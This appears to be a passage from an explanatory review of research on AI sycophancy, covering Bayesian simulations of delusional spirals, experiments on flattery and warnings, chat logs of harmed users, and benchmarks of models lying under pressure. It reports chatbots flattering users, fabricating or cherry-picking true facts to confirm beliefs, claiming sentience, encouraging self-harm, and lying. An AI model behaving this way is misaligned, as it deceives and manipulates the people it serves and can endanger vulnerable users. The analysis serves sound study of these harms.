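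What Ann says affects how likely she is to hear about a reader who finished. If π is 0.5 and she says that the manuscript is good, the probability that the chatbot reports such a reader is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. If she says that it is bad, the probability is only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. As she becomes more convinced that the manuscript is good, she says so more often and therefore hears more evidence for it.

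| Reports of finishing, minus reports of giving up | Ann's credence that it is good | Chance that the next report supports this |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

At the start, the evidence slightly favours the truth. But one misleading report is enough to raise Ann's confidence in the false hypothesis to 60%, and above that level she can expect to hear more evidence for it than against it. If the conversation continues indefinitely, the chance that she ever reaches 99% is about 31%. With an impartial chatbot, it would be (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

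Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Even at a π of 0.1, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At a π of 1, half of the users spiralled. The other half became certain of the truth, but only by luck, because such a chatbot amplifies whatever the user happens to say first.

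False reports could mislead people even without sycophancy, so Chandra and colleagues ran a comparison with a chatbot that, with probability π, makes up a report without regard to what the user has said. This chatbot also caused spirals, but fewer at every π above 0. When π is 1, its reports are no better than coin tosses, so naive Ann's odds wander up and down at random. The chance that they reach 99% for the false hypothesis within 100 rounds is about 23%, less than half the rate for the sycophant, because the random reports do not become more favourable to that hypothesis as she becomes more convinced of it.

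### Choosing among true facts

Chandra and colleagues tested whether stopping chatbots from making things up would solve the problem. Their "factual" sycophant reports only true results but chooses the one that best supports what the user has just said. It never asserts anything it does not believe, so it would satisfy the sincerity condition in every round.

Suppose Ann says that the manuscript is good when it is bad. Each of the two readers then finishes with a probability of only 0.4, but the chance that at least one finishes is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. So in 64% of such rounds, a chatbot that is always sycophantic can tell her about a real reader who finished. Naive Ann believes that the readers she hears about are picked at random, and if they were, a majority of finishers would suggest a good manuscript.

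In the simulations, naive users spiralled less often with the factual sycophant than with the fabricating one, but the rate still rose with π, and the increase was significant even at π = 0.1. The factual sycophant has a smaller effect because a naive user who keeps stating the false hypothesis hears more support than opposition from it only when π exceeds about 0.42, compared with about 0.17 for the fabricating one.

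This protection depends on the chatbot having only two facts to choose from, a number that Chandra and colleagues picked for convenience. With ten readers, at least one would finish a bad manuscript 99.4% of the time. A factual sycophant could then support almost anything Ann said, nearly as reliably as one that lies. Real chatbots usually have far more facts available, so for naive users the benefit of accuracy may well be smaller than the simulations suggest.

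### What a warning changes

The other remedy is to warn users. Suppose first that Ann knows that the chatbot fabricates and that π is exactly 0.5. It agrees with her with probability 0.8 if she is right and 0.7 if she is wrong, so agreement multiplies her odds by only 8/7. A fabricating sycophant never disagrees, so disagreement can come only from the impartial strategy. Disagreement therefore multiplies the odds against her claim by 1.5, as much as if the chatbot were always impartial. The same was true of criticism from the kind Bea. Starting from even odds, Ann would need 35 agreements to reach 99%, and one disagreement would cancel about three of them.

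The informed user in the simulations does not know π, which makes her task harder. She starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then infers both π and the truth from the conversation. She knows exactly how each strategy works. Like the pragmatic listener in models of polite speech, she reasons about a speaker addressing someone more trusting than she is.

The chatbot's first agreement also multiplies her odds by 8/7, but later ones count for less because a long run of agreement makes her suspect flattery. If Ann keeps saying that the manuscript is good and the chatbot always agrees, her odds approach but never exceed 1.5:1, so her credence stays below 0.6 however long the conversation lasts. Naive Ann's credence would have passed 99% after 12 rounds.

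A fabricating sycophant can make informed Ann certain of something false only if it sometimes disagrees with her. Suppose she says the manuscript is bad and the chatbot tells her about a reader who finished it. She knows this report is honest, so she gives it full weight, even though it supports the false conclusion. The report also lowers her estimate of π, which makes the chatbot's later agreement more convincing.

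A moderately sycophantic chatbot disagrees often enough to seem trustworthy. Suppose Ann says in every round that the manuscript is good, and the chatbot agrees 64% of the time. She would expect this rate if the manuscript were good and π were 0.1, but also if it were bad and π were 0.4. She could distinguish the two cases by arguing the other side for a while. If she said that the manuscript was bad, the chatbot would agree 46% of the time in the first case and 76% in the second. But in the model, she argues the other side less often as she becomes more convinced that the manuscript is good.

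| User | Chatbot | Rate of catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Fabricates | Rises with π from nearly zero to 50% |
| Naive | Factual | Lower, but still rises with π |
| Informed | Fabricates | Much lower; significantly above the impartial rate for π from 0.1 to 0.5, then declines from 0.6 |
| Informed | Factual | Lower than for naive users; rises with π, significantly from 0.2 |

The chatbot that fabricates at random generally did less harm to informed users than the fabricating sycophant did, except when π was 0.8 or more. At those values, random falsehoods are hard to detect because they do not follow the user's opinions.

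Surprisingly, informed users spiralled more often with the factual sycophant than with the fabricating one. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truths are harder to detect statistically than fabrications. Another likely reason is that users learn more from the factual sycophant. If Ann knows that π is 0.5, its agreement multiplies her odds by 1.38, compared with 1.14 for the fabricating sycophant. Learning more makes her certain more often, usually of the truth but occasionally of something false, while the fabricating sycophant often leaves her undecided.

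### How often can an ideal Bayesian be fooled?

Some of the coverage made the simulations sound more conclusive than they are. For example, The Decoder titled its article *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, though the evidence for the effect comes from simulations of a formal model. The meaning of "ideal" is more important, because it differs between the two kinds of user.

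Naive Ann applies Bayes' rule without error, but she gives no credence to the possibility of flattery. Bayes' rule can never raise a credence of zero, so she would keep trusting the chatbot even if it agreed with two opposite opinions a thousand times. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) states that a rational Bayesian will be misled if she assumes that the chatbot's examples come from the true distribution when they do not. Her false certainty comes from a false assumption about the speaker, much as it did when Ann overestimated how much Bea valued truth.

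Informed Ann has no such excuse, but there is a strict limit on how often she can be fooled. Chandra and colleagues do not calculate this limit, but doing so requires only Bayes' rule.

Suppose again that the manuscript is bad, that Ann knows π to be 0.5, and that she says it is good. With probability 0.7 the chatbot agrees and her odds on the false hypothesis rise by a factor of 8/7. With probability 0.3 it disagrees and they fall by a factor of 2/3. The average factor is

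0.7 × 8/7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.

So on average her odds on the false hypothesis do not move. Each message multiplies her odds by its probability if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Since the hypothesis is in fact false, weighting each factor by how often the message occurs cancels the denominators and leaves the numerators, which add up to 1. Her odds are therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. For naive Ann the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 1.25, so her odds on the false hypothesis grow by an average of 25% whenever she says that the manuscript is good.

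If many informed Anns all start at odds of 1:1, and each stops talking if her odds on the false hypothesis ever reach 99:1, the average of their odds is still 1. If a fraction *x* of them reached 99:1, they alone would contribute at least 99*x* to the average, so *x* can be at most 1/99, or about 1%.

This limit holds for conversations of any length and for any strategy the chatbot uses, including one that selects true facts, provided that Ann's beliefs about the strategy are correct. If she does not know π, the limit applies to the average rate over all the values she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thought each one was at the start, so the rate at some values can exceed it. But even if every spiral happened at a π between 0.1 and 0.5, where the fabricating sycophant did significant damage, the average rate in that range could be at most about 2.5%.

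Ann's starting credence also matters. Few people begin with even odds that they are trapped in a false universe. If an informed user starts with a credence of 1 in 1,000, the same calculation limits her chance of ever reaching 99% to about 1 in 99,000. Even naive Ann would then need 29 net confirmations instead of 12, and she would rarely voice the idea for the chatbot to confirm. Chandra and colleagues note that a more favourable starting credence lowers the rates in all their conditions but leaves the pattern between conditions the same.

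Chandra and colleagues compare their informed user to the judge in Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's theory of Bayesian persuasion, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows his strategy. Suppose that 30% of defendants are guilty and that the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who reports incriminating results for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones will get 60% of defendants convicted. He succeeds because the judge's threshold for conviction is only 50%. If it were 99%, he could get fewer than 1 in 200 innocent defendants convicted. Chandra and colleagues use a threshold of 99%, so their comparison, though sound in principle, greatly overstates the danger to an ideal user.

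The phrase "even ideal Bayesians" is justified only in the modest sense that an informed user runs a somewhat higher risk of being misled by some sycophantic chatbots than by an impartial one. Chandra and colleagues anticipate the objection that this increase is small. They argue that small risks matter at scale, quoting the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a fair point about public health. But anyone who is 99% sure of many things should expect to be wrong about some of them, and an impartial chatbot also occasionally misleads its users by chance.

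They also present their ideal users as an upper limit on how robust real people could be. This doesn't follow for the naive user. A stubborn person who distrusts chatbots reasons less well than naive Ann but would be harder to delude. The informed user also doesn't explain Torres's case very well. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but they kept spiralling. An ideal reasoner with the same suspicion would rarely have done so.

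The model also leaves out much of what happens in real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) finds in chat logs that users and chatbots amplify each other's delusions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) suggests that a moderately sycophantic chatbot might also mention things its users would otherwise neglect.

### What Ann tells her friends

Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, simulated the same model and also found that informed users were well protected. At a high sycophancy rate, about 45% of naive users became deluded, but almost no informed users did. He then asked what happens when Ann stops talking to the chatbot and talks to a friend.

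In Konigsberg's extension, Ann gives the friend evidence that fits her current beliefs. If she is sure that the manuscript is bad, 40% of the readers she describes finished it, and if she has no idea, 50% did. The friend takes her reports as honest and updates on them. Konigsberg measures "contagion" by how far the friend's final credence differs from what it would have been if Ann had used an impartial chatbot. After ten rounds with a naive Ann who used a fully sycophantic chatbot, the difference was about 10%. An informed Ann passed on 85% to 95% as much contagion as a naive one. Konigsberg concludes that vigilant users protect themselves but not the people around them.

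This result depends heavily on Konigsberg's measure. Informed Ann often ends up with a credence near 0.5, because she has realised that her chatbot is unreliable and has learned little from it, so her friend learns little from her. If Ann had used an impartial chatbot, she would probably have known that the manuscript was bad, and her friend would have learned this too. Konigsberg counts the difference as contagion, but at least part of it is missing knowledge rather than false belief. This is still a loss for the friend, and a company that ignored it would underestimate the harm of sycophancy.

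His explanation is that a naive user sounds so odd that her friends discount what she says, while an informed user's moderate views raise no alarm. This is plausible, but in the model the friend never discounts what anyone says. Konigsberg also describes Ann as truthful, but she makes up readers to match her beliefs. If she had told the friend only her own credence and where it came from, he could have allowed for the chatbot's influence.

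### Two kinds of user and a way back

*Playing games with knowledge* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) also distinguishes users by what they want. In its example, two people each tell a chatbot, "I think my neighbor is watching me." One is a "growth-seeker", who wants to find out whether this is true. The other is a "validation-seeker", who has already decided and wants to hear that he is right. A sycophantic chatbot treats them identically because they say the same thing.

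Beaumaster and Schrater call this a cheap-talk game, with users as the speakers and the chatbot as the listener. The label fits in one respect, since any user can claim to want the truth without penalty. But in Crawford and Sobel's model, as with Ann and the ambitious Bea, talk becomes vague because the two sides want different things. Here a chatbot designed to satisfy each user would give the growth-seeker honest evidence and the validation-seeker agreement, so neither would have a reason to hide what he wanted. The simulated chatbot treats both alike because its rule ignores the user's type. The users do not choose their messages strategically either. The remedy Beaumaster and Schrater propose is closer to a costly signal, which is a different kind of model.

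The remedy begins with "friction". When a user's uncertainty is collapsing and his confidence is rising, the system moves his credence 30% of the way back towards 0.5, so a credence of 0.9 becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. A growth-seeker accepts this change. A validation-seeker resists and reverses 60% of it, ending at about 0.85.

Their main proposal, Belief Versioning, adds a memory of the user's earlier beliefs, much as programmers save versions of their code. The system saves a version when the user is still reasonably uncertain and his credence is not changing quickly. If he keeps resisting friction, the system classifies him as a validation-seeker and restores the last saved version.

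They ran 1,000 simulated conversations of 50 turns under each of several methods, with a sycophancy rate of 0.9. They counted a conversation as a spiral when the user's credence passed 0.9, a threshold that Chandra and colleagues' naive user would pass after six net confirmations instead of 12.

| Method | Users who spiralled | Average final credence |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 53.6% | 0.54 |
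| Friction alone | 16.6% | 0.40 |
| Belief Versioning | 9.0% | 0.32 |
| Continuous friction | 0.0% | 0.50 |

Beaumaster and Schrater reject continuous friction despite its perfect score, because it works by stopping anyone from learning anything. They propose also requiring every such method to produce an average final credence outside the range from 0.45 to 0.55. The worry behind this test is a good one, but the average can also be 0.5 when everyone's beliefs have moved a great deal, if half the users become certain of the truth and half of a delusion. The average without any intervention, 0.54, falls inside the range too, but Beaumaster and Schrater list it as a pass.

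Several of the other numbers should be read with caution. In Chandra and colleagues' model, even a chatbot that always fabricates misleads only half of its naive users, because the other half happen to start with the true belief. Beaumaster and Schrater report higher figures, 53.6% at a sycophancy rate of 0.9 and 70.2% at 0.99, so something besides agreement seems to be pushing their users towards the false belief. Belief Versioning leaves 9.0% of users spiralling at a rate of 0.90, but they report 21.3% at 0.91 in their appendix, and one extra percentage point of sycophancy can hardly explain that increase.

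The contrast between the two types also depends on an assumed recovery rate. In the main simulation, which assumes that validation-seekers recover 60% of the ground they lose to friction, 38.7% of them spiralled, compared with only 0.8% of growth-seekers, a ratio of 48 to 1. When validation-seekers recover 30%, the figures are 11.2% and 6.1%, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. The system also identified users' types correctly only 55.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

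Beaumaster and Schrater then replaced the simulated chatbot with GPT-4o, prompted to be highly sycophantic, and kept the simulated user. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, every user spiralled without intervention, compared with 47% with friction alone and 16.5% with Belief Versioning. However, about 40% of GPT-4o's replies neither clearly supported nor clearly opposed the user, and these were counted as support. When they counted those replies as opposition instead, the ranking of the two methods reversed: 55.8% of users spiralled without intervention, none with friction alone and 37% with Belief Versioning. They report both versions and do not claim to know which is closer to the truth. Neither version treats a vague reply as no evidence.

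Even under the favourable count, most users with Belief Versioning stayed below the threshold of 0.9, but they were still fairly convinced of the hypothesis, with an average final credence of 0.82. GPT-4o produced almost no spirals without the sycophantic prompt. Beaumaster and Schrater take this to mean that the danger comes more from how companies configure chatbots than from the underlying language models. GPT-4o is an old system, so the test provides little evidence about current ones.

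The rollback is the hardest part to apply to real people. In the simulation the user's credence is a number that the program can overwrite, and the same was true in the GPT-4o test, where the user was also simulated. A real chatbot could remind Ann that last Tuesday she had doubts about her ending, or present the case against the manuscript, but she would decide for herself what to believe. The chatbot would also have to estimate her credence from what she typed. Because the system has no information about whether a belief is true, it would be as likely to interrupt an author who was correctly becoming sure that her book was good as one who was deceiving herself.

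## Do people's beliefs shift as the models predict?

The users in those simulations update their beliefs by programmed rules, which real people may not follow. The models rest on three assumptions about listeners that experiments can check: people take a chatbot's agreement at face value (naive listening), its agreement makes them surer of what they already thought (updating on agreement), and people who know about flattery give that agreement less weight (discounting).

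In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths derive a prediction from naive listening and updating on agreement, and test it on people. Their chatbot is milder than the one Chandra and colleagues simulated, because it only gives the user examples of the kind she would expect to see if she were right, rather than looking for whatever would best support her.

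Suppose naive Ann has a credence of 0.7 that her manuscript is good, and that test readers again finish a good manuscript with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4.

1. Ann says "it's good" with probability 0.7 and "it's bad" with probability 0.3.
2. The chatbot describes a reader typical of whatever she said. The probability that this reader finished is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.
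3. If the reader finished, Ann's credence rises to 0.42/0.54 = 0.78. If not, it falls to 0.28/0.46 = 0.61.

Ann's average credence afterwards is 0.54 × 0.78 + 0.46 × 0.61 = 0.70, the same as before. This calculation does not depend on the manuscript's real quality. If the conversation continues, Ann will still become certain that the manuscript is good or that it is bad, and the chance that she becomes certain it is good is 0.7, whatever its real quality. Many such users would each grow more confident without learning anything as a group about the quality of the work.

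### Guessing the rule

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They recruited 557 people online and showed them the numbers 2-4-6, which followed a hidden rule that all three numbers must be even. Participants guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all.

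| What the chatbot did | Example, if the guess was "goes up by 2" | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed sequences that fitted the guess | 8-10-12 | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ran the game without further instructions | | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Showed sequences that broke the guess | 2-8-14 | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Showed random even numbers | | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A fifth chatbot, told to make participants feel intelligent and correct but not which sequences to show, led 11.8% to the rule.

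The chatbot that confirmed guesses did not lie, since its sequences also obeyed the true rule. It still left people more confident and mostly wrong, as the argument predicts. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect without being instructed to agree. Batista and Griffiths call the two statistically equivalent, but their equivalence margin for discovery rates was 11.9 percentage points, larger than the discovery rate with either chatbot.

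Contradicting people did not clearly help them find the rule. The difference between 8.4% and 14.1% could easily be chance, although the difference in confidence could not. A sequence like 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by 2" but still rises in equal steps, so it may just lead people to another wrong guess. Random even numbers have little in common except being even. About 16% of the people who saw them gave no final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, but these missing ratings are too few to explain the difference between 29.5% and 5.9%.

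The result supports naive listening, though participants had no particular reason to be suspicious. The support for updating on agreement is more qualified. If the numbers run from 1 to 100, 96 three-number sequences go up in twos and 125,000 consist of even numbers. Someone who thought the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that obey the rule should multiply the odds of "goes up by 2" against "all even" by about 1,300 on seeing 8-10-12. Participants' confidence rose by less than 10 points. Confidence may have had limited room to rise, because people who saw random sequences lost 57 points on average and so must have started at an average of at least 57. Even so, agreement seems to have raised confidence less than contrary evidence lowered it.

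Other experiments find that people are slower to change their minds than Bayes' rule requires. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants stated a belief, received an AI's recommendation and could then revise. In 78.6% of cases they changed nothing, and 32 of the 377 participants never revised. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) measured how people revise their opinion of an AI's accuracy after seeing it succeed or fail. They moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Such caution would slow both a delusional spiral and a user's discovery that her chatbot flatters her.

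### Being told one was in the right

Few people care much about a number puzzle. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied quarrels.

They first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done or proposes to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided in every case that the person had, but the models sided with the user in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included forging a signature.

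Three experiments then compared a sycophantic adviser, which endorsed the participant's behaviour, with one that disapproved of it. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn live chat. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

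| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply attributed to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures are differences between people who had the sycophantic adviser and people who had the disapproving one. People also wrote a letter to the other party in the conflict, and 50% of those with the sycophantic adviser apologised or admitted fault in it, compared with 75% of those with the disapproving one.

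Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the adviser more and were more willing to return to it. A naive listener would do the same, because if Ann is already fairly sure she was right, an adviser that agrees with her looks accurate. An informed listener would also wonder whether the adviser agrees with everybody.

These experiments had no neutral adviser, because people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. So we can't tell how much of each difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Criticism should move even an informed listener. Praise from the kind Bea raised the informed Ann's credence from 0.5 to 0.63, and Bea's criticism lowered it to 0.1, so three quarters of the gap came from the criticism. A large gap between flattered and criticised participants is therefore strong evidence that advice changes minds, but weaker evidence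 that people listen naively to praise.

### Do people notice?

Listeners can't discount flattery they don't notice. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix faulty machine-learning programs using two chatbots in turn, one that went along with their misconceptions and one that corrected them. Students kept more of their misconceptions and did worse at the task with the agreeable chatbot. Yet they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. The sample is small, but the result is good evidence for naive listening, since the students had both chatbots to compare.

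People are better at recognizing flattery when it is heavy and they are asked about it. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people replies to workplace and personal conflicts, ranging from critical to effusive.

Participants recognised each step up in flattery. Their trust in the AI and their opinion of its competence rose from the critical to the mildly supportive replies, then fell as the praise became excessive. This looks like discounting, but Yu and Rau measured opinions of the AI, not what people came to believe about the conflict. Their questionnaire also asked whether the AI was just saying what the listener wanted to hear, which may itself have made participants suspicious.

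Some users develop that suspicion on their own. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined discussions among ChatGPT users, some of whom had concluded that its feedback was meaningless because it would validate any position. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which praise from a speaker who praises everything should not change the listener's beliefs. But people who write about flattery online have already noticed it, so their posts are weak evidence of how common this suspicion is.

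### Do people who know discount it?

In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants read identical replies that the researchers attributed either to a person or to an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its advice lower, but it influenced them just as much. However, the effects were larger among people who thought their adviser more objective. The others may have discounted the advice, or people may have called an adviser objective because it had convinced them.

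Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested explicit warnings in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. Participants saw either no label or one of three banners, stating that the chatbot was an AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

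Telling people only that the chatbot was an AI made no detectable difference. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and its perceived objectivity by 0.11. People's belief that they had been in the right was 0.08 to 0.09 lower with the warnings, which was not statistically significant, and their willingness to make amends did not reliably change.

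The paper's title draws a sharper contrast than these numbers support, and the labels may have helped slightly. A fall of 0.09 is not very different from a fall of 0.11, even if only the larger one is statistically significant. The researchers had also decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be worth having. Of the four comparisons between an explicit warning and no label, only the one for the longer warning's effect on making amends rules out an effect of that size.

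Even so, this is the clearest evidence against discounting as the models describe it. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, knowing that a chatbot might be sycophantic protected users from most spirals. Here, a warning that stayed on screen throughout the conversation had little or no effect on what people concluded. Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so we can't say what share of the flattery's influence the warning removed. Some people who saw no warning may also have been suspicious already.

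Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling their warnings did not reduce. They also cite earlier research in which insincere flattery influenced people who recognised it as insincere. Flattery may also work because a chatbot gives reasons as well as verdicts. Ann could check Bea's point about the clear prose even if she didn't trust Bea, but Bea never mentioned the plot. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A warning might make someone distrust the chatbot's verdict without telling them what the chatbot left out.

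### Flattery without agreement

A chatbot can also flatter someone while arguing against their view. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The researchers gave the model one view to defend, the other, or neither. A control group recorded their own thoughts instead. All 616 participants rated their opinion before and after on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far).

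Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model argued for that view, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it argued for that one. When the model was assigned no view, it still moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Frantzi and colleagues found sycophancy in 87% to 98% of the conversations, but detected no association between sycophancy and how far opinions moved. They did find that it was associated with people feeling that the model was on their side, enjoying the conversation and finding the model persuasive.

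People who initially disagreed with the apparent leaning of the model with no assigned view moved further towards it. If the model had simply strengthened whatever people already thought, their opinions would have moved apart. This makes it harder to explain all of chatbots' influence by updating on agreement.

But the researchers observed sycophancy rather than assigning it, and only about 40 conversations lacked it, which leaves few for comparison. They also counted a conversation as sycophantic if the model disagreed so gently that the user's view went effectively unchallenged. In the simulations, a sycophantic message is instead evidence for the user's opinion. Evidence selected to support an opinion may affect beliefs even if a pleasant manner does not.

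### Records of real spirals

An experiment that drove people into delusion would be unethical, so Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the conversations of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through a support group. One of the 19 had died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers devised 28 labels and used a language model to apply them. In a check on 560 messages, its labels matched the majority judgment of human raters 78% of the time.

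- Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages.
- Chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of theirs. (The paper's introduction gives more than 80%.)
- Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%.
- Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. Chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%.
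- Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases.

In the logs of real conversations, users voice false beliefs and chatbots support them, as in the simulated spiral, but this doesn't establish that the support caused the beliefs. Everyone in the sample reported harm, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. The 70% figure therefore measures how common sycophancy is when there is a spiral. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the rate of sycophancy when there is no spiral, and Cheng and colleagues found a lot of affirmation in answers to ordinary requests for advice. The 70% also includes messages that only summarise what the user said, as an attentive listener might.

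The causation could also be reversed, since a user who is becoming deluded gives an agreeable chatbot more delusions to agree with. The same problem affects another finding, that conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romantic interest may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express it.

The logs also cast doubt on the idea that users treat the chatbot purely as a source of evidence. All 19 users attributed sentience to the chatbot and expressed affection or friendship for it. A user who considers the chatbot a friend may agree with it for reasons that likelihood ratios don't capture.

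Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of borderline cases, including worrying patterns of use that led to no reported harm. Those records would provide part of the comparison missing here.

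## Is a language model that agrees with its user insincere, and is it deceiving?

The chatbots in those logs endorsed many false beliefs, but whether they were insincere depends on what they themselves believed, which is hard to establish.

Suppose Ann asks a chatbot to mark her manuscript out of ten. If she tells it nothing else, it gives the manuscript 4. If she adds that she thinks the manuscript is excellent, it gives 8. At least three stories fit these answers:

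- The chatbot still thinks the manuscript deserves 4, so the 8 is a misreport.
- It took Ann's opinion as evidence and now thinks the manuscript deserves 8. Its answer is sincere, though perhaps gullible.
- It has no opinion of the manuscript in either conversation, and both marks are bluffs.

Bea's answer about how many pages to cut mixed honest learning with misreporting in the same way. We could separate the two only because we had made up her private estimate and so knew what it was, whereas a researcher studying a chatbot has to find its private estimate.

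### Finding out what a model believes

Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses two standards for attributing beliefs. Under the looser one, we may say that a system believes something if doing so helps us predict what it will do. The stricter one also requires an internal structure that reflects the belief, such as a sentence in an inner language of thought.

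The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it a neutral question and treat the answer as its belief. By this test, the chatbot believes Ann's manuscript deserves 4. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe. The neutral answer comes from a conversation in which Ann never gave her opinion, so if her opinion changed the chatbot's view, that answer no longer shows what the chatbot believes.

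A more careful researcher also checks for consistency. If the chatbot thinks the manuscript deserves 4, it should give about the same mark when asked again, and should advise against sending the manuscript to a publisher. Checking this helps distinguish opinions from guesses. But the researcher also asks these questions outside the conversation with Ann, so the answers don't show what the chatbot believed while it was talking to her.

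Researchers can study that conversation directly by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They typically train a detector on labelled examples, then apply it to new ones, but it may not work outside the situations it was trained on. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) describes a detector of sycophantic answers that was 99% accurate on wording like that of its training examples, but 51% accurate, no better than chance, when users pushed back after the model had answered. Even a reliable detector might find information that the model represents but doesn't use in choosing its answer.

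### Lying under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models lie by comparing what they say under pressure with what they say when asked neutrally. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by having it write a press statement. The researchers also asked the model about the proposition three times without pressure, and added two related questions if the answer was a yes or no. If these answers were inconsistent, they recorded that the model had no belief. If the model's statement under pressure contradicted a consistent belief, they counted it as a lie.

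This count leaves out honest mistakes. Ren and colleagues complain that developers often confuse honesty with accuracy. They cite Anthropic's 2023 model card, which described honesty evaluations as testing whether models gave accurate and factual information. A model could do better on such a test just by learning more facts.

Ten prominent models lied on between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

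Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers in a way meant to release it from the role it had been playing. Its reports of whether it had lied matched their labels 84% of the time. This supports the method, but a model could recognise afterwards that a statement was false without having intended to deceive anyone when it made it. Ren and colleagues' definition of lying includes an intention to be believed, but they built this intention into the scenarios and did not test whether the model had it.

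Most of the pressure in the benchmark also differs from a wish to please the listener. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six types of scenario, which include continuing a draft that contains falsehoods and producing disinformation on request. Someone who requests disinformation knows what he is getting, so anyone it deceives is someone else.

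The benchmark excludes questions of opinion and prompts that might change the model's beliefs, such as a claim that new evidence has appeared. This makes it easier to classify a contradiction as a lie. But a user's stated opinion might also change a model's beliefs, which makes sycophancy hard to classify.

### How much should the user's opinion count?

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, address this problem by comparing how models respond to the user's opinion with how they respond to someone else's. They asked models to estimate probabilities in three kinds of task: predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether it was acceptable in a given culture. Each question came in three versions. In the "abstract" version, the model received some evidence but no opinion. In the "third-party" version, it was also told that a person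 with a common first name expected a particular outcome. In the "user" version, it was told that the user expected that outcome.

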